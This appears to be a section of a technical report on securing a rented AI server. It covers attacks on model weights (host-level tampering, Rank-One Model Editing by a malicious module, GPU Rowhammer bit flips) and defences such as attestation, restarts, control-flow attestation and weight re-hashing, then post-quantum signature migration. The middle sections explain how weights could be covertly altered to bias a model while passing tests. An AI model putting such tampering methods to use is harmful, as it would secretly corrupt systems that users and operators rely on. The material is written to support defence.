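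Many components have that privilege. Eclypsium lists software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, identifies the host machine, including its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. Eclypsium suggests that even a slight bias introduced by an attacker into a model that writes software could lead to weaker certificate checks or an unsafe choice of library.

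Secure boot would stop an attacker who had to load an unsigned driver, but not one who exploited a flaw in a signed driver. GPU attestation would detect neither attack, because it doesn't cover the kernel driver or the weights.

The demonstration is less worrying for a server in confidential mode. An NVIDIA spokesperson told reporters that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this kind of attack. That is mostly right for the company's server, because the attacker would first have to get inside the CVM or find a flaw in the hardware isolating the CVM and the GPUs. On an ordinary AI server, where the host can write to the model's memory, those protections help only if the operator turns them on.

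Two altered answers also can't show how reliably an attacker could steer a model without damaging its other answers. Two independent hardware security experts reportedly endorsed the findings, and Eclypsium reportedly briefed the NSA and CISA. Eclypsium sells monitoring for firmware and hardware, so it benefits if customers worry about attacks that other security products miss. That is a reason to be careful with claims about how likely such attacks are, but it doesn't undermine the basic result, which follows from how computers work.

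### Rewriting weights from inside the CVM

Confidential mode does not protect a model from software that the company itself lets into the CVM. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes a lab test of this kind of attack. A malicious Python module running in the same program as the model rewrote weights in GPU memory to corrupt the model's answers.

Their attack used Rank-One Model Editing, a technique that other researchers had developed for correcting individual facts in language models. A layer of a model multiplies its input by a table of weights. The technique adds a small correction to the table that changes the output for one chosen input k:

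new W = W + (desired output − W × k) × kᵀ / (k · k)

Here is a toy layer with two inputs and two outputs. The attacker wants the input (1, 0) to give (5, 1).

| | Original weights | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 2, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Second row | 0, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Output for input (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (5, 1) |
| Output for input (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |

The second input still gives the same output. In a real model the inputs overlap, so the edit affects other answers somewhat. The real technique adjusts the correction to reduce this. But the example shows why a company could run a thousand test questions after such an edit and find nothing wrong.

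Neither secure boot nor attestation would catch the edit. If the module was part of the company's disk image, the CPU's launch measurement covered it, but the company had approved that measurement. Somebody would have had to find the malicious module before the company approved the image.

### Flipping bits without writing to them

An attacker can change weights without permission to write to them. Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. In an attack called Rowhammer, the attacker reads one row repeatedly, which can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. Normal access controls don't stop this because the attacker reads only memory it is allowed to read.

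The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* reports that Rowhammer, an attack already known from CPU memory, also works on GPUs with GDDR, the memory in most graphics cards. The researchers cut a machine learning model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit, according to Osborne (2026) in *AI’s hidden attack surface*.

One bit can do so much because of how computers store numbers. At one byte per weight, a common format has one bit for the sign, four for an exponent E and three for a fraction F. For ordinary values, the size of the weight is

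2^(E − 7) × (1 + F/8).

A weight of 0.5 has E = 6, or 0110 in binary, and F = 0. If the first exponent bit flips, E becomes 1110, or 14, and the weight becomes 2⁷ = 128, which is 256 times its proper value. The error can then spread through every later layer. Flipping the last fraction bit would change 0.5 to only 0.5625, which would probably do no noticeable harm. The attacker therefore needs to flip the right kind of bit.

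Later attacks did more than ruin a model. GPUBreach, demonstrated on NVIDIA's RTX A6000 workstation card in 2026, used flipped bits to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. A program that controls its own page tables can read and change other programs' data, including model weights.

The standard defence is error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits with the data. In a small version, the memory stores four data bits and four check bits. Three of the check bits each cover a different group of positions:

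- Check 1 covers bits 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers bits 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers bits 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If one bit flips, the numbers of the failed checks add up to its position. The last check bit covers the whole group and fails when an odd number of bits have flipped.

| Bits that flip | Group checks that fail | Overall check | What the memory does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 and 4 | Fails | Corrects bit 6 |
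| 5 and 6 | 1 and 2 | Passes | Reports an error it can't correct |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 4 | Fails | "Corrects" bit 4, leaving four wrong bits |

With three flips, the memory reports a successful correction but returns bad data. Real ECC works on larger groups of bits, but codes of this type have the same limit. GPUThor, a later attack in 2026, targeted error correction, so the company should keep ECC on but not treat it as a complete defence. It should also watch the count of corrected errors, because an attacker trying to flip three bits in one group would probably cause many single flips in the process.

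The A6000 results don't carry over directly to the GPUs in the rented server, because the H100 and B200 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a different physical layout from the A6000's GDDR. But HBM is still DRAM, so there is no reason in principle for it to be immune.

The company has a better reason not to worry much about Rowhammer. To hammer GPU memory, an attacker has to run a program on that GPU. The company's CVM has all eight GPUs to itself, and the operator can't submit work to them while they are in confidential mode. An attacker who could run programs in the CVM would have easier ways to change the weights. Rowhammer is a more serious problem for cloud services that run several customers' programs on one GPU.

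Secure boot and attestation neither prevent nor detect any of this. After the flip, the GPU still has genuine firmware in its approved configuration, and it will sign a report confirming that.

### Measuring and restoring more of the server

One response is to measure more components, starting with the BMC and the GPU board's management controller. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* sets out what this would require. Each device's vendor has to vouch for the device's identity before shipping it, the device has to sign its claims in a standard format, and a verifier has to check those claims against a policy.

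An eight-GPU server has about two dozen kinds of updatable firmware. If the company accepts two versions of each of 24 components, there are

2²⁴ ≈ 16.8 million

acceptable combinations. A single hash of the whole server would therefore be useless in practice. If each component reports separately, the company needs only 48 known-good values, but it has to get them from many different suppliers. For some of the smaller parts, nobody may publish them.

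Extending measurement to these parts would catch old or altered firmware in them. It would not catch an exploit that runs only in the BMC's memory, and whether it would help against a flaw like Supermicro's depends on which component does the measuring.

The operator also needs a way to restore firmware after a compromise. Eclypsium found in 2019 that malicious code planted in a server's BMC could remain there when the server passed to the next customer, an attack it called Cloudborne. A provider can rewrite all the firmware from a clean copy between customers, but it shouldn't rely on the BMC to rewrite its own firmware, because a compromised BMC could report success and keep the malicious code. A separate chip that controls the flash memory, like the external root of trust on some NVIDIA boards, can rewrite the firmware more reliably.

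NVIDIA's researchers also recommend simpler measures. They advise operators to put BMCs on an isolated network, install updates quickly and log changes to firmware, settings and logins. They also suggest asking suppliers how they build and test the firmware. A company renting a server can't do most of these things itself, so it would have to require them in its contract.

### Attesting again and restarting

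According to the Trusted Computing Group, customers now expect "continuous, remote proof" that the machines running their sensitive work are genuine and behaving correctly. Repeating attestation provides only part of that proof, because the firmware measurements mostly date from the last start-up and a new report won't show that someone has exploited the firmware since then. Repeated checks can still reveal revoked certificates and parts that have restarted with different firmware.

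The company gets more from a restart followed by a new attestation. The restart clears malicious code that exists only in the CVM's or GPU's memory, makes the GPU check its firmware again and loads fresh weights from the encrypted file. With weekly restarts, such code would last three and a half days on average if it arrived at a random time. Even vLLM's slow default loader would take only about nine minutes per restart, less than 0.1% of the week.

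Restarting the CVM is a reasonable defence against someone who wants to bias the model's answers for months, but a poor one against theft, since a terabyte can leave an unrestricted server in hours. An attacker can reuse the same flaw after the restart unless the company has fixed it. The BMC also keeps running when the CVM restarts.

### Control-flow attestation

A more ambitious approach, called control-flow attestation, checks what a program does while it runs. The verifier first works out every path the program could legitimately take through its code. The machine then records the path the program took and sends it to the verifier. Suppose step 2 can lead only to step 3. If the record shows step 5 right after step 2, an attacker has probably diverted the program, even though its code hasn't changed.

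Researchers have developed this for CPUs over many years. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, present the first version that covers a CPU and a GPU together. Most of them work at NVIDIA. They divide the possible attacks into five classes and compare them with earlier defences:

| What the attacker does | Earlier defence |
|---|---|
| Diverts the CPU program | Control-flow attestation for CPUs |
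| Diverts a GPU program while it runs | None |
| Alters a GPU program before it loads | A hash check on the GPU, as in a system called SAGE |
| Swaps one genuine GPU program for another | None |
| Changes how many threads a GPU program runs with | None |

The fourth attack is hard to detect because it uses only genuine components. In one example, a robot has one approved model for detecting obstacles and others for different tasks. An attacker who makes the CPU start the wrong model could leave the robot reporting "no obstacle" most of the time. WarpGuard detects this by recording which point in the CPU program started each GPU program and comparing it with a list of the GPU programs allowed at that point. It checks the thread settings in the same way.

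Recording the path of every thread on a GPU would produce far too much data. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction at the same time. WarpGuard records one path per warp, so a million threads need 31,250 records. When threads in a warp take different branches, the GPU runs each branch in turn.

Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. It detected a known attack in which oversized input to a GPU program overwrites a return address, the stored location where the program should continue. They describe the overheads as "moderate" across small benchmarks, a standard accelerator test suite and eight AI workloads. An overhead that is moderate for a robot's safety monitor might be too high for a company renting eight B200s. GPUs have no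 public equivalent of the CPU features that record a program's path in hardware, so WarpGuard must add recording code to every program it monitors.

WarpGuard also trusts the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's CUDA software. An attacker who controlled the host, as in Eclypsium's demonstration, could interfere with the records. Running WarpGuard inside a CVM with a measured kernel and driver would reduce that problem. WarpGuard doesn't cover attackers who inject new code into GPU memory, which is possible because NVIDIA GPUs can execute code from memory that programs can write to.

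### Checking the weights again

Control-flow attestation would not detect most changes to a model's weights. A model with one altered weight normally runs the same instructions in the same order but produces a different output, so the company has to check the weights to detect the change.

It could hash the weights again while the model is running and compare the result with a hash from loading time. Each B200 would have 125 gigabytes to check. The GPU can read its memory at about 8 terabytes per second, so reading the weights takes

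125 / 8,000 ≈ 0.016 seconds,

and the hashing would take longer. Even an hourly check should cost little. It would catch a bit flip wherever it happened, unlike test questions, which catch a change only if it affects their answers.

The check is less reliable against malicious software in the CVM, which could restore the original weights just before each check or report the expected hash. Stealthium, the security company where Stojaczyk and Tinoco work, sells a sensor that links each program started on the GPU to the Python code that started it. Stealthium is also researching a way to identify the code responsible when weights change. A sensor like this has a better chance of catching the edit as it happens, but it adds another privileged program to the CVM, and the company running the model would have to trust it with access to the model.

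## Replacing signature algorithms fixed in hardware

An attacker who could forge signatures wouldn't need any of the flaws in the previous section, because altered firmware would pass secure boot and a fake GPU would pass attestation. Most devices in the rented server rely on RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, and a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key for either from the public key. In the White House budget office memo *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Vought (2026) states that nobody is known to have such a computer but that one may appear in the coming decade.

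A chip's boot ROM and identity key stay fixed after manufacture, so a chip whose ROM can check only RSA signatures will depend on RSA for as long as the chip is in use. A website can change its signature algorithm fairly easily, because its operator can install a new certificate and browsers gain support for the new algorithm through ordinary updates.

### What each layer uses today

| Layer | Signature algorithm | What an update can change |
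|---|---|---|
| GPU boot (Hopper, Blackwell) | RSA-3072 for the image the driver supplies | Possibly that check, but not the ROM's earlier one |
| GPU attestation | 384-bit elliptic curve | NVIDIA's upper certificates, but not the identity key in the fuses |
| TPM | RSA or elliptic curve | Depends on the chip; a virtual TPM is ordinary software |
| HSM | RSA and elliptic curve, plus newer algorithms on recent firmware | Most algorithms, but not the HSM's own first boot check |
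| Intel TDX attestation | 256-bit elliptic curve | Probably the report's signature, but not the CPU's first boot check |
| AMD SEV-SNP attestation | 384-bit elliptic curve, under RSA-4096 certificates | Same as Intel |

According to the Linux kernel documentation, the RSA signature in the GPU boot row belongs to the message that the driver sends to the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). By then the FSP has started its own firmware, which NVIDIA can update, so NVIDIA may be able to change how the FSP checks the message. The ROM checks that firmware before it starts, and no update can change this check. The documentation doesn't list the algorithms that the ROM accepts.

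The GPU's identity key is a harder problem. New firmware could derive a key of another type from the fused elliptic-curve key, but anyone who later broke the elliptic-curve algorithm could calculate the fused key from its public key and then derive the new key too. Caliptra avoids this because its fuses hold a random secret instead of a private key. It can derive separate keys for two algorithms from that secret, and breaking one algorithm doesn't reveal the secret or the other algorithm's key.

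If an installed GPU had another secret from which to derive a new key, it could sign the new key with the old one, and NVIDIA could then certify the new key. This would have to happen while the old signature algorithm was still secure, because afterwards NVIDIA couldn't distinguish the GPU from an impostor.

### Forged signatures and recorded traffic

NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* calls the threat to signatures "Trust Now, Forge Later" and the threat to key exchange "Harvest Now, Decrypt Later".

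The toy RSA key from the first section, with public key (33, 3), shows the first threat. Someone who works out the private key, 7, can sign altered firmware whose hash is 5:

5⁷ mod 33 = 14, and the chip's check gives 14³ mod 33 = 5.

Someone who breaks a signature algorithm can forge attestation reports only from then on. If a company checked a GPU's report in 2026 and somebody breaks the algorithm in 2032, the report was still good evidence when the company relied on it.

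Breaking a key exchange, by contrast, exposes traffic recorded earlier. In the toy Diffie-Hellman exchange, the operator saw only 7 and 22 cross the bus. If the operator kept a recording of the bus traffic and later learned to find the secret exponent, 9, they could calculate the shared key, 20, and decrypt everything sent under it.

The most valuable thing to record on the rented server is probably the short message that delivers the data key, since that key decrypts the weights on the operator's disks. The operator could also record the PCIe traffic or customers' connections. A model from 2026 may be worth little by 2035, but a customer's medical or legal questions could still be sensitive.

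Wrapping the data key with AES is much safer than wrapping it with RSA. According to the guide *CNSA 2.0*, AES with 256-bit keys should keep 128 bits of security even against a quantum computer. The company can use a hybrid key exchange for its network connections. This combines a conventional shared secret with one from ML-KEM, a post-quantum method, so an eavesdropper has to break both. The company can't make this change to the session between the driver and the GPU, because NVIDIA controls both ends of that protocol.

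### Hash-based signatures and their one-time keys

LMS and XMSS are signature schemes that depend only on a hash function. In a small version, the signer picks two secrets, A0 and B0, and hashes each three times to get A1, A2, A3 and B1, B2, B3. The public key is A3 and B3. To sign the number 1, the signer reveals A1 and B2. The checker hashes A1 twice and B2 once, which should give A3 and B3.

Nobody can turn this into a signature on 2, which requires A2 and B1. Hashing A1 gives A2, but getting B1 from B2 would mean running the hash backwards. The protection disappears if the signer uses the same key again, this time to sign 3:

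| Number | Values the signature needs | How the attacker gets them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B2 | The signer reveals them |
| 3 | A3, B0 | The signer reveals them |
| 2 | A2, B1 | Hashes A1 and B0 once each |

Each key can therefore sign only once. LMS puts many one-time keys under a single public key by hashing their public halves together in a tree, much as dm-verity does with disk blocks. A tree with 15 levels allows 2¹⁵ = 32,768 signatures, enough for ten a day for about nine years.

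The signer has to keep a reliable record of which keys it has used. If an administrator restored the signing HSM on Wednesday from Monday's backup, the HSM could reuse Tuesday's keys. *CNSA 2.0* explains that NIST therefore requires signing to happen in hardware that manages this record. A vendor with two signing sites could give each site its own tree and have its chips accept either public key.

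These schemes suit firmware, which a vendor signs a limited number of times under controlled conditions, but not attestation, where a device signs on request and the operator could use up its keys or try to restore its old state. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026) presents the NSA's list of approved algorithms, in which LMS and XMSS are only for software and firmware.

### ML-DSA and the cost of larger signatures

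For general signatures, the NSA approves ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of a scheme based on lattice problems. The idea is to hide a secret in equations that contain small errors. In this toy version, the secret is 3, the error is 1 and all arithmetic is mod 101. The public key is 17 together with 17 × 3 + 1 = 52. To sign a message:

1. The signer picks a random small number, 5, computes 17 × 5 = 85 and keeps only the tens digit, 8.
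2. The signer hashes the message together with the 8. Suppose the result is 2.
3. The signature is 2 and 5 + 2 × 3 = 11.

The checker computes 17 × 11 − 2 × 52 = 83. The tens digit is again 8, and hashing the message with 8 gives 2, so the signature is valid. The checker also requires 11 to be small. Without the error, anyone could find the secret by dividing. ML-DSA-87 has 1,792 small secret numbers and an error in every equation, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve such equations.

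The new schemes take up more space than the old ones, as these sizes in bytes show. The LMS row is for one common setting.

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-3072 | 384 | 384 |
| 384-bit elliptic curve | 96 | 96 |
| LMS, 192-bit hashes, 15 levels | 48 | 1,620 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |

Vought's memo puts ML-DSA signatures at roughly 1 to 2 kilobytes, which is too low. Even the smallest version has signatures of 2,420 bytes.

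The hash, key and signature in the driver's boot message now total 816 bytes. They would total 1,716 bytes with LMS and 7,267 with ML-DSA-87. With ML-DSA-87, the keys and signatures in a GPU's five certificates would grow from about 1 kilobyte to 36. That is easy for a server to handle, but it could be awkward for a small controller with fixed-size buffers.

The larger keys don't need more fuses if the chip stores only a hash of the key. The ROM code is a bigger concern, and simpler code is especially valuable there because nobody can patch it. Checking an LMS signature is nearly all hashing, which a boot ROM has to do anyway. ML-DSA-87 needs its own arithmetic and a table of 14,336 numbers, or about 57 kilobytes at four bytes each, though carefully written code can generate the table in pieces.

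A third option, SLH-DSA, is also hash-based but needs no record of used keys. Its signatures are much larger, about 17 kilobytes for the smallest "fast" version. The NSA's *CNSA 2.0* excludes it from national security systems, but Germany's BSI recommends it in case weaknesses are found in lattice-based schemes.

### Signing with two algorithms

In November 2026, Anthropic circulated a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, which made a lattice weakness easier to imagine. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that breaking ML-DSA with this attack would take vastly more computation than with earlier attacks, which are already far out of reach. The group expects the attack to improve but can't tell whether that will make ML-DSA easier to break. It still recommends moving to the new standards at the highest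 security level, and encourages combining schemes based on different mathematics.

For firmware, that means putting a conventional and a post-quantum signature on the same image. The chip has to require both to be valid. If it accepted either one alone, an attacker would only have to forge the weaker one.

Caliptra version 2 has a hardware engine for ML-DSA-87. The vendor and the owner both sign each firmware bundle, which CHIPS Alliance calls "dual signature verification". In version 2, each signs once with an elliptic-curve algorithm and once with either LMS or ML-DSA-87, so a bundle has four signatures. Caliptra can also use an ML-DSA-87 key to identify itself during attestation.

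Verifiers also have to stop accepting old credentials. Stern points out that if 99% of a network's devices switch to post-quantum encryption, about 98% of its connections are safe, since both ends need it. Identity doesn't improve gradually like this, because an attacker can impersonate any device using whichever old credentials the network still accepts. If the company's key service accepted even one GPU model with elliptic-curve certificates, an attacker could pretend to have that model.

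### Migration deadlines

CNSA 2.0 is the NSA's set of approved algorithms for national security systems, which include classified and military networks. Other federal systems follow the White House's executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*.

| Date | Requirement | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Prefer the new algorithms for signing firmware | National security |
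| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must support the new algorithms | National security |
| 2030 | Firmware signing must use only the new algorithms | National security |
| End of 2030 | Post-quantum key exchange | High-value and high-impact federal |
| End of 2031 | Post-quantum signatures | High-value and high-impact federal |

The NSA also wants equipment that can't support the new algorithms removed from national security systems by 2030. For the wider federal transition, the deadline for signatures is the end of 2031, and Vought's memo gives the remaining systems until 2035. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) is therefore too broad when it describes the executive order as moving the deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030.

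The order puts key exchange before signatures, presumably because adversaries can record traffic today and decrypt it later. The NSA gave firmware signing one of its earliest dates because devices can keep the same boot check for their whole working lives. The NSA's reasoning is more persuasive for accelerators, since a GPU bought in 2027 and kept for six years will still be in use after the 2031 deadline.

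These dates do not bind a private company renting a server, but they may affect what it can rent, because chipmakers that sell to the government have to meet them.

### The December 2026 announcements

On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the transition to post-quantum cryptography. Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems* reproduces the release, in which the agency warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". Buyers who overlook them may have to replace the hardware. The release also mentions discoveries by AI companies that affect some current cryptography. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) report that the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies said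 in a joint statement that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) says the NSA's six steps will take months to years, and that some must be done in order. It takes "immediately" to mean "start now", and warns that rushing new algorithms onto equipment that can't handle them would cause outages.

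Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave more detail on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods, but they said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. Otto had linked the NSA's call to those papers three days earlier. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

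A weakness in a signature algorithm doesn't necessarily make forgery practical. If it did for the algorithm a GPU's boot ROM uses, the operator could sign altered firmware and write it to the board's flash memory. NVIDIA couldn't repair installed GPUs with an update, because the ROM would keep accepting forged signatures. Rollback limits wouldn't help either, since a forger can put any version number in the image. An external root-of-trust chip that uses a different algorithm might still block the firmware. Attestation might also detect it, if unaltered code measures the firmware.

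A broken attestation algorithm would be worse for the company. NVIDIA's root certificate is public, so an attacker could calculate the matching private key and issue certificates for GPUs that don't exist, without touching a chip. NVIDIA could replace the root and the other upper certificates, but each installed GPU would keep its old identity key, and anyone who had seen its certificate could impersonate it. The company would then have to rely on physical controls and the operator's assurances.

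Hopper and Blackwell use RSA for the documented boot check and an elliptic curve for attestation, so breaking one algorithm wouldn't automatically defeat both protections. AMD's CPU attestation also uses both algorithms, but in a single certificate chain, so breaking either is enough to forge an attestation. For example, an attacker who can forge RSA signatures can certify a fake CPU key.

### What vendors have shipped

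HSM makers are furthest ahead because they can add algorithms through firmware. In 2025, Thales and Entrust added ML-DSA to their HSMs, and AWS added it to its key management service. A vendor can already sign firmware with the new algorithms, if its chips can verify the signatures. Certification is slower. The R Street Institute reports that only 16 post-quantum implementations of any kind had FIPS 140-3 certificates as of September 2026.

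TPM makers have changed less. In 2022 Infineon released a TPM that checks its own firmware updates with XMSS. This protects the updates, but the chip still signs its quotes with RSA or an elliptic-curve algorithm. The Trusted Computing Group has since added ML-DSA and ML-KEM to the TPM specification, though a TPM already on a motherboard may lack the memory for them.

There is much less evidence of change in accelerators. NVIDIA offers cuPQC, a library that runs post-quantum algorithms on its GPUs, but the library speeds up users' cryptography and doesn't affect how the GPU checks its own firmware. AMD has announced post-quantum security for its Spartan UltraScale+ programmable chips, which are a separate product line from its Instinct accelerators.

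In *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), Keenan Skelly of the security company Divergent Labs advises asking every vendor in writing for its post-quantum plans. For an accelerator, the buyer should ask which signature algorithms the boot ROM can verify and whether the chip leaves the factory with a post-quantum identity key. A promise of future firmware support would answer neither question.
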